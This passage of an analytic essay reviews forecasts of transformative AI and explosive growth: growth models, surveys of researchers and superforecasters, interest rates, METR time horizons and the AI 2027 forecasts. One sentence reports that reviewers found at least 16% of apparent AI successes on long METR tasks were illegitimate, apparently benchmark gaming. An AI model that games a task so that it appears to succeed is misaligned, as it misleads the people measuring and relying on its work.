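*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) questioned the gradual account. According to Davidson, Garfinkel instead proposed one slow step up in growth around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether b equals 1, meaning that growth rises in proportion to output, when any b above zero leads to infinity. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his own results suggest that one equation does not fit the whole of history. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of his simulations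 from earlier data, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and growth since 1990 has been unusually slow compared with the model's predictions.

Some evidence supports gradual feedback between people and ideas. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another until about 1500. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But population may not explain the match, since Eurasia, for example, seems to have started with more plants and animals that people could domesticate. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

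If past growth came in jumps, another jump is possible. Hanson's model from 2000 describes the past two million years as a series of growth modes, each with a steady rate much faster than the last. The transitions correspond to toolmaking, farming and industry. Steady growth since 1900 fits Roodman's model poorly, but Hanson's model predicts steady growth within a mode. Hanson extended the pattern and suggested that the economy would double in a matter of days in the next mode.

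A later forecast, which Epoch AI lists as "Phase transitions and AGI", uses these modes to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. It uses the number of times the economy doubled between past transitions to derive a probability distribution for the number of doublings before the next one. This gives a 3% chance of advanced AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100.

At 3% growth the world economy doubles every 23 years, which leaves time for a little over three doublings between Epoch AI's 2023 review and the end of the century. A 21% chance over that period is about 7% per doubling. If growth slowed to 2%, there would be time for only about two doublings, and the probability would fall to roughly 15%.

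This approach gives a weakly supported probability for the century. It relies on two or three transitions, and the result depends on which distribution the forecaster fits to them. The forecaster also has to assume that AI will cause the next transition or soon follow it, and economic history provides no evidence for that.

### Would advanced AI cause explosive growth?

Davidson wrote his report to test an objection to Cotra's forecast. He argued that any strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out AI that raises growth to 20–30%.

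Davidson found no such reasons. Growth of 30% would be unprecedented, but so was growth of 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. Standard models can explain the steady growth since 1900 by a growing number of researchers, which offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. These models imply that economic growth will slow if population growth does. But when Davidson changed them so that machines could replace workers, they typically produced explosive growth.

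He estimated a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth by 2100, and a more than one-third chance that it would then do so. Multiplying the two gives his overall estimate of more than 10%.

Only the one third comes from economics. To show that such AI was plausible this century, Davidson cited the survey of AI researchers (about 30% or 60% by 2080, depending on how the question was worded), Cotra's model (about 70%) and his own prior (about 15%). His 10% relies partly on those forecasts, so it can't count as further evidence for them.

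In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Epoch AI researchers Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) later examined the same step from advanced AI to growth and set out three ways it could happen.

The first is the feedback between output and ideas. Research is getting harder, but growth would still accelerate if doubling the number of machines and AI workers raised output by at least 60%, according to the best available estimate for the United States. Duplicating every factory and everyone in it should raise output by about 100%.

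Explosive growth could also come from adding AI workers alone, without any new ideas. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the hardware for one AI worker cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, that is cheap enough for growth above 30% if the economy invested a fifth of its output, which is not unusual. But the 10^15 figure is the same estimate of the brain's computing power that Cotra's model uses. If the brain needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the economy would have to invest all its output to grow that fast, unless chips became cheaper.

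The third way is a single large rise in output as AI takes over many tasks in a short time. This one also shows how much the remaining tasks could hold growth back. Once AI makes the other tasks almost free, total output rises by a factor of:

**(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))**

- f is the share of tasks that AI can't do.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily the economy can make do with more of one task and less of another. Lower values mean worse bottlenecks.

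If AI can't do 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. If it can't do 25% and σ is one third, output rises only eightfold. Economists have estimated σ for labour and capital in the United States at between 0.45 and 0.87, but nobody knows whether that range would apply to tasks in a mostly automated economy.

The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. A 100-fold rise over 17 years means growth of about 30% a year, but over 40 years it averages 12%. Erdil and Besiroglu expected much of the growth to come near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the worst bottlenecks. But that growth will come only if AI eventually does those tasks, and people may always want a human carer, for example, or insist that humans make important decisions.

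Land and energy would also eventually limit growth, but not necessarily soon. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world could use about 1,000 times as much energy as it does now and build on roughly 100 times as much land. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth because governments would have strong economic and military reasons to allow AI.

They reached the same verdict of "unlikely" on most of the objections. But if six independent obstacles each had a 10% chance of preventing explosive growth, there would be a 47% chance that at least one did. As Erdil and Besiroglu point out, the real obstacles are not independent, so the combined chance should be smaller. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", but warned against putting much confidence in that figure because it depends on applying economic models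 far outside the conditions they have been tested in. For similar reasons, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called both their review and Davidson's report useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

### What economists expect

Most economists forecast far less growth than this. In the survey of long-run growth that Davidson used, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. Davidson argued for discounting the result because the respondents were not specialists in such long forecasts, and nobody had asked them about extreme outcomes or mentioned advanced AI as a possible cause.

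Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) address part of that complaint in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public, and asked them to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first with no assumptions about AI and then under three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030.

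In the slow scenario, AI can complete half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can complete almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

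| Forecast | Annual growth of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Typical government and private forecasts, long run | 1.7% |
| Typical government and private forecasts, medium run | 2.0% |
| Median in each of the five groups, no assumption about AI | 2.5% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% |
| Experts overall, rapid scenario | About 4% |

The rapid scenario seems to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, at least the part about AI doing most jobs at a similar cost. Yet the economists expected it to add only about one percentage point to annual growth. Over 20 years, that would make the economy about a fifth larger than it would otherwise be. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

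The economists probably didn't give these answers because they don't take AI seriously, since on average they gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views about how very capable AI would affect it, rather than about how soon such AI would arrive.

Other economists' estimates differ partly because they concern different kinds of AI. Daron Acemoglu estimated that realistic near-term use of AI would add only 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from the tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. Anton Korinek modelled an economy with AGI, in which productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. Acemoglu's low estimate isn't evidence against Korinek's, because Acemoglu studied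 AI that leaves most work to people.

The survey is better evidence against explosive growth because it asked economists about AI that can do most work. The economists can point out that electricity and computers took decades to change the economy and never produced growth anywhere near 30%. Supporters of the growth models can reply that those technologies still needed human workers, whereas AI in the rapid scenario mostly would not. History can't settle this, since no economy has ever had an unlimited supply of labour. The economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario, and some of them may have given explosive growth a real chance even though the median was 3.5%.

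Even if the doubts about growth are right and it stays below 5% until 2100, AI that can do most human work could still arrive by then. Regulation or slow adoption could keep growth at 3.5% without showing that Cotra's forecast was wrong, because her definition doesn't require people to use the AI. Davidson's test was stricter than it needed to be in this respect.

Growth economics therefore removes an objection to the compute-based forecast but doesn't provide a separate probability. It can help estimate the chance that AI would transform the economy once it exists. If Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of transformative AI and Davidson's one-third chance that explosive growth follows are both right, the chance of explosive growth this century is about 22%. Someone who trusts the economists in the 2026 survey should put it lower.

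## What do researchers, forecasters and markets expect?

The only direct forecasts in Karnofsky's table are Cotra's model and a survey of AI researchers. Researchers have since answered the same questions again, forecasters with good records have answered similar ones, and interest rates give a rough idea of what investors expect. The forecasters mostly give AGI at least a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, which is higher than Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds. But seemingly minor changes in wording can lower the figure to below 50%.

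### The surveys of AI researchers

The survey Karnofsky used, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The team asked most respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

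The same project ran larger surveys in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes both.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance, every task | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

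The median date for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't seem to explain the shift, since researchers from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

Forecasts for nearer milestones moved much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and the expected dates for these came forward by only one year on average. So respondents probably don't work out their distant forecast from the nearer ones, and a single year of impressive products may be enough to change their distant forecast.

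Other surveys from the same period gave similar dates. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked a broader range of experts almost the same question, and the median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. But some groups of respondents differed widely. In the 2016 survey, people with first degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it to take 74.

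Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which supports Karnofsky's suspicion that respondents hadn't thought very hard about their answers. One advantage is that the survey can't have attracted mainly people with strong views on the subject.

### How the wording changes the answer

Respondents in 2023 expected machines to master every occupation about 70 years after they had mastered every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two forecasts.

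The wording of the question affects the century probability more than any other feature of the surveys. In each survey, the median date for automating all occupations falls after 2100, so researchers who got that question gave full automation less than a 50% chance this century. Karnofsky's figure of 70% by 2100 came from the other version of the question.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, the researchers asked people when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

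Thinking about hard cases first may make people more realistic, or it may focus their attention on distant dates. The 2016 answers about AI researchers suggest that people struggle to imagine machines doing a particular job. Respondents from Europe, North America and Asia expected the automation of AI research to take between 80 and 124 years, depending on the region, even though respondents as a whole expected machines to do every task within 45 years.

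The late dates are weaker evidence against transformative AI, which could arrive even if AI still couldn't automate a few occupations. The inconsistency gives more reason to distrust the surveys' precision than to prefer the later date.

The way the survey asks for a forecast also affects the answer. Half the respondents gave the probability of an event by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the years by which they expected fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the median date for AI being able to do every task was 34 years away in the fixed-year version and 17 years away in the fixed-probability version. The published date of 2047 combines the two, because nobody knows which version produces better forecasts.

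This effect can't explain the change since 2022. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

Survey figures for 2100 are also uncertain because the fixed-year questions usually stop 50 years ahead, which was 2073 in the latest published survey. For the half of respondents who were asked these questions, any figure for 2100 depends on the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted to their answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

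### A forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute spent four months collecting forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity. It rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made their final forecasts by 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and a follow-up survey asked about AGI more directly. Hadshar reports these medians:

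| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 21% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 75% | 85% |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 13% | 25% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2100 | 3% | 10–19% |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and few of those experts specialised in AI.

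In the follow-up, the superforecasters gave AGI a lower probability for 2070 than they had given Bostrom's affirmation for 2050. The follow-up defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or would transform the world as much. It also surveyed more people and did not reward accuracy. These differences may justify some of the gap, but the gap is also another sign that a question's wording can matter as much as its date.

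The last row is even harder to reconcile with Karnofsky's claim. If growth above 15% would require AGI, the superforecasters' medians imply only about a 4% chance that AGI would lead to such growth. Davidson thought there was more than a one-third chance that sufficiently advanced AI would produce growth above 30%. The tournament supports the view that AGI is likely this century, but its superforecasters did not expect explosive economic growth.

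### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the general public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, the question required a commercially available AI system to meet two conditions:

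- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that would happen, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

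The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which implies a 60% chance by then. The date at which AGI becomes more likely than not is therefore around 2057 or 2058. (This is approximate, since it combines the medians of separate answers.)

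The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble before with questions about what panelists will say. An earlier wave asked what percentage of the panel would describe AI progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that somebody certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then restored the original wording in its report.

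The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for a probability. But the panel could take years to agree that AGI exists, so forecasters may give slightly later dates than they would for AGI itself.

The eighth wave repeated only one long-range question from 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale for technologies, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

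On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Those levels are probably the closest match to a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The AGI answers imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, but they fit Karnofsky's view that AI could transform society before it met the stricter standard of AGI.

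### Metaculus and individual forecasters

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users. According to Grace and colleagues, its median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) reports that the median later rose somewhat. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still placed prediction markets' central estimates in the 2030s.

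These dates are much earlier than the panel's, perhaps partly because people who choose to forecast AGI on a website are more likely to expect it soon. Metaculus also decides its AGI questions largely by whether a system passes a set of tests, which an AI could pass long before it could replace most professionals.

FutureSearch also tracked well-known individual forecasters, including those of the AI Futures Project. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, but FutureSearch's author admitted to feeling able to predict it.

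The probabilities for 2100 have been steadier. Superforecasters gave 75% in 2022 and 80% in 2026, though the questions differed. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong competition records, gave an 81% chance of an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person.

### What interest rates imply

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to test whether investors expect transformative AI soon. They argued that if investors did, long-term real rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high.

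People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people lend and more people borrow, so the real interest rate rises. Share prices are harder to interpret, because hopes of large profits would raise them while fears of catastrophe would lower them.

A standard formula captures both effects:

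**r = ρ + γg + δ**

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is how much people prefer to consume now rather than later.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.
- δ is the annual chance of extinction.

If γ is 1, certainty that growth would rise from 2% to 30% would add 28 percentage points to the real interest rate. But nobody is certain, and a chance of transformative AI has a much smaller effect. For example, if a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and AI has by then made everyone extremely rich or killed them, the payment will be worth almost nothing to the bond's owner. A 50% chance that one of these happens therefore roughly halves the bond's value today, which raises its annual yield over the 30 years by only 2.3 percentage points.

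| Chance of extreme wealth or extinction within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 4.6 points |

The real yield on 30-year American government bonds was about 1.6% at the end of 2022 and about 2.5% in mid-2025. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the earlier figure that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. The later yield still looks too low for investors to be nearly sure that AI will transform the economy within 15 years, but it is consistent with them seeing a substantial chance. If AI explained the whole rise of 0.9 points, the calculation above would imply that investors had raised their probability by about 24 percentage points. AI almost certainly doesn't explain the whole rise, because government borrowing and monetary policy also affect these yields, which were above 3% around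 2000.

The test also provides little evidence about the second half of the century. American inflation-linked bonds last at most 30 years, so their prices barely reflect what investors expect after the mid-2050s. Someone could fully accept the evidence from bond prices and still give transformative AI a two-thirds chance by 2100, as long as much of that probability fell late in the century.

Low rates could also mean that investors expect very capable AI but doubt that it will change growth much. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only about one extra percentage point of growth in their rapid scenario. If investors agree, then by the same formula, real rates would rise only about a point even if investors were certain that AI would soon surpass people at most tasks.

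Markets can also be wrong, and a failure to anticipate explosive growth would be hard to correct. An investor who expects such growth can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays off in time to be useful only if other investors change their minds before the growth arrives.

### How well have these groups forecast AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that people would have made quite accurate forecasts by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

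Todd also underestimated AI progress in his own forecasts. In 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. He had assumed that progress would slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace, but it did not.

The 2022 tournament produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

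The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technological progress in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026, experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

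However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were mostly close to the results. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on a test of simple computer use, and AI scored 72.6%. People can apparently forecast AI progress fairly well a year ahead, at least on some benchmarks.

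AI researchers made their largest known error in a much longer-range forecast. Todd reports that in another survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The LEAP experts came closer but also expected progress to be far too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) records a median chance of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

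### What the errors mean for 2100

Underestimating the speed of progress affects a forecast's expected date for AGI more than its probability of AGI by 2100. Suppose the superforecasters of 2022 were right about everything except speed, and AI is advancing twice as fast as they assumed. They gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2100, which was 78 years away, so the corrected forecast would reach 75% in 39 years, around 2061. The chance by 2100 would also rise, but by at most 25 points, and perhaps by much less, because some of the remaining doubt may have nothing to do with speed. A forecaster might think, for example, that governments will ban AGI or that current methods lack something that no benchmark measures.

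It is also unclear whose long-range views deserve more trust. In the tournament, people who did well on the short-range questions and people who did badly had similar views about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The institute hasn't reported the same comparison for AGI dates, so the forecasting record so far is a weak reason to prefer the experts' 85% to the superforecasters' 75%.

Most of the errors also concern what AI can do rather than how much it changes society. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks but expects society to change slowly has therefore been wrong only about capabilities, which matter less than social effects for whether AI becomes transformative.

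The error about mathematics is more relevant to 2100 than the missed benchmarks are, because it comes from a long-range forecast by the same kind of respondents who supplied Karnofsky's 70%. The 2023 respondents expected AI to produce publishable theorems about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. They misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI, so their date for when AI could do every task may also be badly wrong. That date isn't necessarily too late, though, because it depends on the last task AI masters, and mathematics was only one of the tasks they expected to take longest.

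## What do measured trends in AI ability add?

Cotra compared AI with the brain because in 2020 nobody had a better way to judge how far AI was from transforming the world. Forecasters now mostly measure what AI can do and how fast it is improving, then extend the trend. They don't need to know how much computation a brain does, and they can find out within months if a forecast is going wrong. But they still have to decide how much measured ability would be enough to transform the world, and whether an AI that does well on test tasks could do the rest of people's work.

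### METR's time horizon

The most influential measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the leading companies' models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete at success rates of 50% and 80%, measured by how long the tasks take human experts rather than the AI.

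METR's procedure, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises, works as follows:

1. People do each task, most of them in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. Each AI attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

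One can write the curve as:

**P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

- P is the chance of success.
- t is how long the task takes a person.
- h is the AI's 50% time horizon.
- β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

From 2019 to 2025 time horizons doubled about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate for the period after 2023, which is faster, at one doubling every 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158). At that rate time horizons grow about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the older trend. The estimates don't depend much on the exact set of tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set in January, and most results stayed within the earlier margins of error.

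In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that her own forecast soon looked too low. In January, when the longest 50% time horizon on record was about five hours, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of those it had guessed how long a human would take instead of measuring it. Metavert reports that reviewers also found at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, and that by October several newer models still had no published time horizon.

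*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update METR released on 20 November, which added much longer tasks and some that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that AI remains weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

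### What a doubling measures

Equal multiples of task length aren't always equal steps in difficulty, which matters when extending an exponential trend in time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This makes recent doublings more comparable with one another than with earlier ones, but nobody yet knows whether the pattern continues for tasks that take months.

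The kind of task matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% time horizon about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's. An AI with a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks might therefore manage 240 hours, or six working weeks, of easily checked work, but only four to six hours of typical work at an AI company.

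One reason is that developers train AI by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a computer can check them. So progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to choosing a research question or judging whether an argument is sound.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed attempt to turn time horizons into dates. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a co-author, explains that the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but that Kokotajlo's own median had already moved later by publication, so the title was not a consensus median date.

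Part of the forecast behind the scenario extended METR's trend until it reached the time horizon of a "superhuman coder". Lifland, one of the forecasters, put that horizon at ten years, and a colleague put it at six weeks, a difference of about 80-fold. If the time horizon doubles every four and a half months, this disagreement changes the forecast date by less than two and a half years.

The shape of the curve mattered more. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal, the blogger who later found the error in the expert panel's questions, pointed out in June 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity after:

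**T / α**

- T is the time the first doubling takes.
- α is the proportion by which each doubling is shorter than the last.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Roodman's growth equation also reaches infinity in a finite time. The formula doesn't include the starting time horizon, so a far less capable AI's time horizon would become infinite on the same date. One reader reduced the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035.

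titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain and given weak reasons for it. They had argued, for example, that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be easier than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal thought the opposite was more likely, since an amateur could do many week-long jobs by following tutorials, but a year-long job usually needs somebody with years of experience.

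Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He disagreed on broader questions of method but accepted several points, agreed to withdraw one argument for the superexponential curve, and allowed for uncertainty about the 10% in a revised model. The group later defended the curve's general shape, arguing that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

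That is a good argument that the curve has to bend upwards at some point if such AI is coming. But it doesn't show that the bend comes this decade, and it assumes that such AI will arrive, which the forecast is supposed to establish.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which works roughly like this:

1. The user extends METR's trend and chooses the time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
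2. The date at which the trend reaches that time horizon determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.
3. The model simulates the growth of effective compute, allowing for limits on chips and investment and for AI that speeds up AI research. It repeats this many times with different inputs.
4. After coding, the model estimates when AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing and learning from experiments, will match that of the best human researchers. The group calls an AI at that level a Superhuman AI Researcher.

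Step 3 resembles Davidson's takeoff model, but tests of AI replace the brain as the way to estimate the compute required.

The new model gave dates three to five years later than the old one, with a median of about 2032 for full coding automation. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. A year later, the size of that speedup surprised the group.

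The dates soon moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new rate of one doubling every four months, that change alone moves his median about six months earlier.

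### Three methods and one date

In August 2026 the group acknowledged serious weaknesses in the time-horizon method. Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one did, and people who disagreed about the shape of the curve got very different dates. So the group added two other methods.

One method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work twice as fast with AI, the speed-up is 2 and the gain is 1. The simple version assumes that the gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

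It is hard to know how much AI currently speeds up work. METR's experiments measured a speed-up by a factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR (2026) warned in February that this was probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Anthropic's staff reported an average factor of 4, but self-reports have problems too. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their AI use in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

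The disagreement has a moderate effect on the date if Kokotajlo's other two estimates are right:

| Current speed-up | Where it comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff's own reports | September 2027 |

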